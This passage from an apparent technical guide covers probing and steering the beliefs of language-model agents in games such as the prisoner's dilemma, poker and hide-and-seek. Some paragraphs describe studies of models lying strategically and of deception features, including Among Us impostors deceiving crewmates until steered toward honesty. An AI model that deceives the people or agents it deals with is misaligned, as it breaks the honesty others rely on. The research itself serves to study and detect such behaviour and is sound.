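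| The same history, with a note that the counterpart always defects or that it plays tit for tat | The note and the belief | The note or the belief |
| The same history and note, with or without a correction saying the note is false | The correction and the belief | The correction or the belief |
| The same prompts, where the agent's written reasoning reaches different conclusions | The reasoning and the belief | The words in the reasoning, or the belief |
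| The same prompts, given to copies of the model fine-tuned to expect different counterparts | The weights and the belief | Another effect of the fine-tuning, or the belief |
| Any games, read after the agent sees the result | The result, along with any other differences | The result |

No single comparison isolates the belief, so the investigator needs a probe that passes several. A probe that counts defections will fail on the matched games, and one that detects the words "always defects" will fail when a correction follows them. If a probe passes both tests and also distinguishes the fine-tuned copies, it is most plausibly measuring a belief.

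The comparison with the same prompts works only if the probe reads activations from the agent's reasoning or answer. At the end of identical prompts, the model's activations are the same apart from tiny numerical differences, so the probe can't tell the runs apart. The activations differ only after the model starts writing, because its word choice is partly random.

If both agents use the same network, the investigator should also test the probe with a partner that behaves differently, for the reasons given in the section on reinforcement learning.

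### Features with misleading names

A sparse autoencoder can make a weak readout look more convincing because its features come with names. *Feature-Based Analysis of Safety-Relevant Multi-Agent Behavior* (Kapros, Kapros and Moodley, 2025) describes a hackathon project in which two Llama 3.3 70B agents played the prisoner's dilemma. The experimenters assigned each agent a strategy, such as always cooperating or always defecting, and measured which features were active as the model processed the game's history.

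In an early analysis, a defecting agent scored highly on a feature named "People falling for deception or trickery", while a cooperative agent scored low on such features. But in a later analysis, features related to deception appeared almost regardless of the agent's strategy. Kapros and colleagues concluded that agents in this game systematically develop representations of deception, though they were not sure why.

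A simpler explanation is that the features responded to the story. The prompt told each agent that it had been arrested for a serious crime, was being questioned separately from its partner, and might worry that the partner would confess. Deception is a natural topic in that scene, whether or not the agent intends to deceive. The experimenters could have tested this by giving the model the same story with no decision to make, or the same game with neutral names for the actions. Either way, a feature that is equally active in cooperators and defectors can't explain why some agents defected.

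Features can also fail to activate when their labels suggest they should. DeLeeuw, Chawla and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, found that features automatically labelled "deception" rarely activated when models lied strategically. Even a feature that detects deception may not influence it. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, found two features that detected deception well in the game of that name, but could not use them to make the model lie less. An investigator should therefore test a labelled feature the same way as any other probe.

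### Checklist for a belief readout

Before using a readout to explain a failure, an investigator should do the following:

1. Write down what the readout should measure and what result would count against it, before looking at the failed game.
2. Take the reading before the agent sees the result, and remove anything from the prompt that gives away the counterpart's strategy.
3. Compare the probe with predictors that use only the moves, the number of defections, or details such as the length of the prompt.
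4. Train the same probe on arbitrary labels, and on an untrained copy of the network.
5. Test it on new games, wordings and counterparts, keeping all rounds of a game together. Reword the failed game too, and check that its reading stays the same.
6. Check that related readings agree, such as the counterpart's strategy and its expected next move.
7. Include agents that received a claim about the counterpart but had good reason to reject it. Then remove the claim and test the probe again.
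8. Include games with misleading evidence and, if possible, a copy of the model trained to hold a known false belief.
9. Check the probabilities as well as the ranking. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma example, cooperation pays when the probability of tit for tat is at least 0.27. A probe that reports 0.2 instead of 0.4 would reverse the diagnosis, even if it ranked every game correctly.
10. Report the checks that the readout failed or that nobody ran. If it has passed the others but nobody has tested whether the agent uses the information, describe it as information in the activations rather than as the reason for the agent's action.

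## Changing a belief to see whether behaviour follows

A probe can pass the checks in the previous section and still read information that the agent never uses. To find out, the investigator changes the belief, keeps everything else the same, and observes what the agent does. If an agent stops defecting against tit for tat after the investigator corrects its belief, the wrong belief was probably part of the cause, and correcting it is a remedy, at least in that game.

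The investigator can change a belief by steering the agent's activations, which requires access to them, or by stating the belief in the prompt, which works with any language model.

### Steering along the probe's direction

A linear probe's weights, *w*, give the direction in which the activations have to move for the probe's score to rise fastest. Steering adds a multiple of that direction to the activations. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, write it as:

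*h′* = *h* + λ × *w* / ‖*w*‖

Here *h* is the list of activations, ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*, and λ sets the strength. A negative λ pushes the other way. For an agent that defected against tit for tat, the procedure would be as follows:

1. Replay the game up to the round in question and record the agent's probability of cooperating.
2. Run the network again up to the layer where the probe works best.
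3. Add the vector to the activations of the last token, and let the remaining layers finish.
4. Record the new probability of cooperating.
5. Repeat with several strengths, with the vector reversed, and with random vectors of the same length.

The steering strength λ can be calculated in advance. Steering raises the probe's score by λ‖*w*‖, and for a yes-or-no probe that score is the log odds. If the probe gives tit for tat a probability of 0.1, the score is log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, so λ‖*w*‖ must be 2.2 to bring the probability to 0.5. The score at that layer rises by this amount whether or not the network uses the direction, so only a change in the agent's behaviour, not a higher score, is evidence that its belief has changed.

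The random vectors matter because any large change to the activations can disturb a network. Fan and colleagues warn that steering a feature too strongly produces nonsense.

### Steering in three games

Sobotka and colleagues steered their models in the matrix games, poker and The Chameleon, using the weights of their probes as steering vectors. They tried five steering strengths on 50 separate games and kept the one that worked best. They then compared the steered model's action probabilities with those in games where the new belief was true. In poker, for example, they steered the model towards believing that its opponent held a stronger card, then checked whether it acted more like it does when the opponent really holds such a card and bets accordingly. A vector with no systematic effect should bring the model's action probabilities closer to those in the comparison games about half the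 time.

In the matrix games, steering brought the models closer in about 70% of 300 trials. It did no better than chance in The Chameleon, or in poker for gpt-oss 20B, where the figure was about 50%. The Chameleon result is weak evidence about beliefs, because the steering vector came from the same untrained readout that had decoded the secret word poorly. Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the decoded beliefs influence the models' actions, but only weakly.

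The 70% figure measures how often play moved in the right direction, not how far. If the target probability of playing A is 0.9, a shift from 0.20 to 0.21 counts as much as a shift from 0.20 to 0.85.

The average may also hide a stronger effect in some games. The payoffs were random, so action A had a one in four chance (½ × ½) of paying more than B against both of the opponent's moves, and B had the same chance of paying more than A. So in half the games, one action was best whatever the model believed, and changing its belief should not have changed its play. If steering succeeded at the chance rate of 50% in those games and at 90% in the others, the average would be 70%.

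An investigator should therefore choose cases where the new belief would change the agent's best action. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma example, a selfish agent does best by playing tit for tat if it assigns a probability of at least 0.27 to its counterpart doing the same. Raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.5 should change what the agent does, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 should not.

### A direction that predicts but is not used

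The intervention failed more clearly in the three-corridor experiment in *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* A probe could predict the partner's corridor well from an agent's memory. Cao took the probe's direction for a corridor, scaled it to the size of the memory state, and added it to that state during a live game. The agent's action probabilities shifted slightly at that step, but its longer-run behaviour did not change. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor shifted the probabilities more than a random vector did (1.35 times as much).

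Cao's most likely explanation is that the direction that best predicts the partner's goal isn't the one the policy reads. Simple geometry shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent's preference for an action depends on its activations through a weighted sum, *v · h*. Steering along the probe's direction changes this preference by:

λ × (*v · w*) / ‖*w*‖ = λ × ‖*v*‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between *v* and *w*. If the two directions are at right angles, steering has no effect, however accurate the probe is. If cos θ is 0.1, steering has a tenth of the effect it would have along *v* itself.

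Such a mismatch can easily arise when several activations carry similar information. Suppose one activation records the partner's column and another records the direction of its last move, and both predict its corridor. The probe puts nearly all its weight on the column because that predicts slightly better, while the policy uses only the last move. Steering then changes an activation that the policy doesn't use. Cao also suspects that the partner's goal was spread thinly over many activations, and the real network was nonlinear, so even a well-aligned push might not have affected the action.

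Language models may also counteract the change. If the investigator steers only the last token, the tokens that record the earlier moves stay the same, so later layers can use the original evidence again.

A large effect can be just as hard to interpret. When Cao injected the direction for "dish" into a trained Overcooked agent, the team's score fell by 20 points. The agent may have acted on a false belief about a dish, or the injection may have disrupted the agent in some other way. A specific change predicted in advance, such as heading for a different corridor, would be much better evidence for the first explanation than a lower score. Overwriting the named facts in a concept bottleneck avoids part of this difficulty, because the policy is built to use those facts.

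### What the decoded beliefs were worth

Steering tests whether a particular direction affects the action. Sobotka and colleagues also asked how much better the models could have played using the information in their activations. In 1,000 matrix games, they decoded the model's belief about how often its opponent played each action, calculated the best response to that belief, and compared its expected payoff with that of the model's own action probabilities.

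The best response would have scored higher in about 95% of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, it would have achieved 96.2% of the improvement possible for a player who knew the opponent's exact strategy. Llama's actual play scored only 34.4% of the way from random play to the best possible play. An agent that picked the better action 67% of the time, regardless of the stakes, would have done equally well.

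The 95% figure counts gains of any size, which makes the problem look worse than it is. For example, a model that gives the better action a probability of 0.98 still earns slightly less than one that always takes it. The 34.4% figure is more informative. The conclusion also held when Sobotka and colleagues replaced each model's probabilities with its single most likely action.

Many of these gains also had nothing to do with beliefs about the opponent. In about half of the games, one action was best whichever move the opponent made, so the models only needed to compare the payoffs to find it. If the best response gave a higher payoff in 95% of all games, it must have done so in at least nine out of ten of these games.

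The models also may not have had a belief to act on. As the previous section described, a linear predictor estimated the opponent's strategy from past moves almost as well as the probe did. Responding to the decoded belief is therefore close to counting the opponent's moves and choosing the best action against them. The result shows that Llama's activations contained enough information for much better play, but not that Llama had drawn a conclusion about its opponent and then ignored it.

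Sobotka and colleagues reply that it makes little difference whether the model acts on some other representation. Every part of the network that reads these activations starts by applying a linear operation to them, so whatever a linear probe can recover is easily accessible to the network too. The information is still present in the layers that form the action, and the model then only has to compare expected payoffs once, using numbers stated in the prompt. If it doesn't, it has failed to turn available information into a good action. They also found the same shortfall using the models' stated beliefs, which involve no probe.

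The stated beliefs are the better answer to the objection about counting, since the model itself produced those estimates. But it produced them in a separate response, and may have worked them out only when asked. The final comparison also isn't trivial for these models, because they had to multiply the belief by the payoffs and answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. The reply justifies saying that the models wasted information, but an investigator still cannot tell from the payoffs whether an agent failed to interpret the opponent's moves or failed to act on its interpretation.

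Good play doesn't require a decodable belief either. In a separate test, Sobotka and colleagues gave models the payoffs and descriptions of two possible types of opponent, then checked how often each model chose the best response to the opponent's true type. Their probes identified the type least accurately when the types differed only in their payoffs, but the larger models played best in this version, with Llama choosing the best response 94% of the time and Qwen3 32B 86%. The models may have acted directly on the moves and payoffs without working out the type. The longer descriptions in the other versions may also have misled the models. An investigator who finds no belief about a counterpart's type therefore can't conclude that the missing belief caused the agent to play badly.

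### A preference for the letter A

Part of the shortfall came from Llama's preference for the letter A. Llama often gave the best response to its decoded belief a probability above 0.9 when that response was called A, but the probability was much lower and varied widely when it was called B. Llama still preferred A when the experimenters listed B first, so it was not just favouring the first option.

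A bias like this could account for most of Llama's poor play. Suppose a model gives the better action a probability of 0.95 when it is called A and 0.40 when it is called B. The average is 0.675, almost exactly what Llama's payoffs imply. These two probabilities are only illustrative, but a bias unrelated to the opponent can look like a failure to act on a belief.

An investigator should check for such a habit before steering anything, since the check takes little effort. If the prompt calls cooperation A and defection B, the investigator can replay the same round with the names swapped in both the history and the question. If the agent defects only when defection is called A, correcting its beliefs would not fix the problem.

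More capable models have less of this problem. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing first, mostly lacked the bias towards B, while GPT-5.4 mini, which didn't reason first, showed it. Even so, best responding to its own stated beliefs would have earned GPT-5.4 mini a higher payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, though this rose to 28.1% with three.

Some of that rise is expected, because beliefs matter more often when each player has three actions. With random payoffs, one action is best against every move in only one game in nine, compared with one in two when each player has two actions. If all the missed gains came from games where beliefs mattered, GPT-5.4 mini fell short in about 17% of those games with two actions and 32% with three. The belief-action gap therefore seems to widen as the choice gets harder, and a model that passes a two-action test may still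 fail in a realistic negotiation.

### Stating the belief in the prompt

The second way to change a belief is to state the new one in the agent's prompt. The investigator replays the game with one added sentence, such as "There is a 90% chance that the other player copies your previous move", and compares the agent's action with its action in the original game. The investigator can then ask the agent what it believes about the other player, to check whether it at least took in the sentence.

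Sobotka and colleagues did this with the models' own decoded beliefs. The models' action probabilities changed a lot, so the models were much more sensitive to a written belief than to the same information in their activations. The written belief also made them less biased towards the letter A, but it did not consistently raise their payoffs in any of the three games.

Xie and colleagues got a better result with GPT-5.4 in hide-and-seek, and included a control that shows why. For 54 decisions from six recorded matches, they gave GPT-5.4 a number for what its opponent expected it to do. The number was GPT-5.4's own estimate in one version, the opponent's true expectation in another, and an expectation from a different match in the third.

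GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 36 of the 54 decisions (66.7%) with its own estimate and in 52 (96.3%) with the true expectation. The true expectation reduced its expected loss per decision by 0.19 points compared with its own estimate and by 0.30 compared with the mismatched expectation. Simply having a belief in the prompt therefore can't explain the improvement, since the mismatched one increased the loss relative to the model's own estimate.

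An investigator should see this result when a wrong belief is the cause. GPT-5.4 could act on a correct belief but had trouble forming one from the moves. Acting on it was easy, though, because a simple rule turns the opponent's expectation into the right move. An opponent that wants to match GPT-5.4's choice will pick whatever it expects GPT-5.4 to pick, and one that wants to avoid it will pick the other action. The matches were also recordings, so the opponent could not adapt to GPT-5.4's better choices.

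The same control gave a different result for a version of Qwen2.5-7B that Xie and colleagues had trained on the game by reinforcement learning. Replacing the true expectation with a mismatched one changed 62 of the model's 600 actions, but it chose the best action equally often with either, so a correct belief did not help it. Someone who saw only the changed actions could have mistaken them for evidence that the model was using the belief properly.

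Supplying the truth is more useful as a test than as a lasting repair, because in a real deployment nobody may know what the other agent believes or intends. A more practical remedy is to have the agent state its prediction before it acts. Akata and colleagues tried this in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) with a game in which two players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. When GPT-4's partner alternated between the two options, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so the two could match only every other round. GPT-4 did predict the alternation when asked. Coordination improved when it predicted its partner's next move before choosing its own, a method that *Agentic Large Language Models* describes as "social chain-of-thought".

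The prompt gave GPT-4 no new information about its partner, so the model must already have been able to work out the partner's pattern but did not use it when choosing a move. Still, the extra step may have helped partly by giving the model more text to reason in. An investigator could separate these effects by having the model write a prediction about something irrelevant before it moves. The remedy also does not help every model. In the hide-and-seek games described earlier, similar questions helped GPT-5.4 against one opponent but hurt a Qwen model against another.

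### Steering preferences, honesty and social skills

Several 2026 studies successfully steered models' social behaviour, but mostly by changing something other than a particular belief. Fan and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B choose between 50 tokens for certain and an even chance of winning a larger prize. Without steering, the model began to gamble when the prize reached about 125 tokens. By adding a probe's direction at layer 48, they could move this threshold to almost any value from 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of about two. Prompting was much less precise. Telling the model to be "barely risky" had no effect, while "slightly risky" made it gamble for prizes of just 20 to 25 tokens.

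They also steered the model in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split 100 tokens and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The smallest offer it would usually accept moved between 30 and 60 tokens. A prompt with worked examples shifted it from about 10 to 40, so steering had less of an advantage here.

These effects are far more precise than those of Sobotka and colleagues, probably because the probes had a different target. Fan and colleagues labelled each training example by what the model chose, which tied the direction to the decision. Such a direction is useful for controlling an agent but not for diagnosing it. A probe trained to separate rounds where an agent cooperated from rounds where it defected might steer the agent very well without revealing why it had defected. Even the label "risk-taking" is uncertain, because the model gambled mainly when the prize was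 large, so the direction may partly represent the size of the prize.

Steering can also improve an outcome without correcting anyone's beliefs. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered the two impostors in Among Us towards honesty and did not steer the crewmates. The impostors stopped deceiving the crewmates, whose share of wins rose from about 49% to 80% with one steering method and 95% with another.

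Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, come closer to the problem of unused beliefs. In their opening example, a model correctly answers that its negotiating partner wants firewood, but offers water when told to continue the negotiation. To fix this, they used two copies of the model. The first copy read the dialogue. The second received activations from one of the first copy's layers and used them to answer questions about what each negotiator believed, wanted and intended. When it answered wrongly, training adjusted a small set of added weights in the first copy's early layers. The second copy later used the improved activations to write the next message in the negotiation.

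In 100 test dialogues, human judges scored how well Llama-3-8B's replies took the partner's mind into account, on a scale from 0 to 1. *CoSToM* training raised the average from 0.165 to 0.485. It also raised the score for negotiating strategy from 0.460 to 0.595, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reached 0.560. The judges rated single replies, so it is unknown whether the models would have reached better deals. The training also changed the model's weights for every dialogue instead of changing one belief in one game. *CoSToM* is therefore a possible remedy for agents that understand their partners but don't act on that understanding, but it is weaker evidence about what caused any particular failure.

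*Mind Your Own Role* (2026), which applies steering to agents with different roles in a team, notes that a vector that is always switched on may disturb behaviour that needed no correction. One solution is to steer only when the activations show the problem. When the vector changes a belief about a counterpart, the investigator would also have to make sure that an agent steered to expect reciprocity still protects itself against one that always defects.

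### When the behaviour does not change

What a failed intervention rules out depends on how the investigator changed the belief:

| Result | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Steering raises the probe's reading, but the action stays the same | That this direction, at this layer and strength, controls the action | The agent uses the belief in another form, later layers undo the change, or the new belief calls for the same action |
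| The agent repeats the stated belief, but the action stays the same | That stating the correct belief is enough to fix the failure | The agent doesn't really accept the statement, has another reason to defect, or cannot work out the best response |
| The action changes just as much with a random vector or a mismatched belief | That the change in action is evidence for the belief's role | The correct belief also matters, but the disturbance hides its effect |

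If changing an agent's belief doesn't change its behaviour, the original belief may still have been wrong. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.1 to its counterpart playing tit for tat, and also subtracts 0.4 points from its own score for every point the counterpart earns. By the thresholds calculated earlier, it will defect. If the investigator convinces it that the counterpart plays tit for tat, it will still defect because it is too competitive. If the investigator instead gets it to care only about its own points, it will still defect because of its wrong belief. It will cooperate only after both changes, so the investigator should test them together as well as separately.

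A successful intervention also needs a check, because telling the agent that its counterpart reciprocates may also suggest that it is supposed to cooperate. The investigator can test for this by telling the agent, in a different game, that its counterpart always cooperates. With the payoffs used here, a selfish agent that acts on its beliefs should then defect, while one that is following the suggestion will cooperate.
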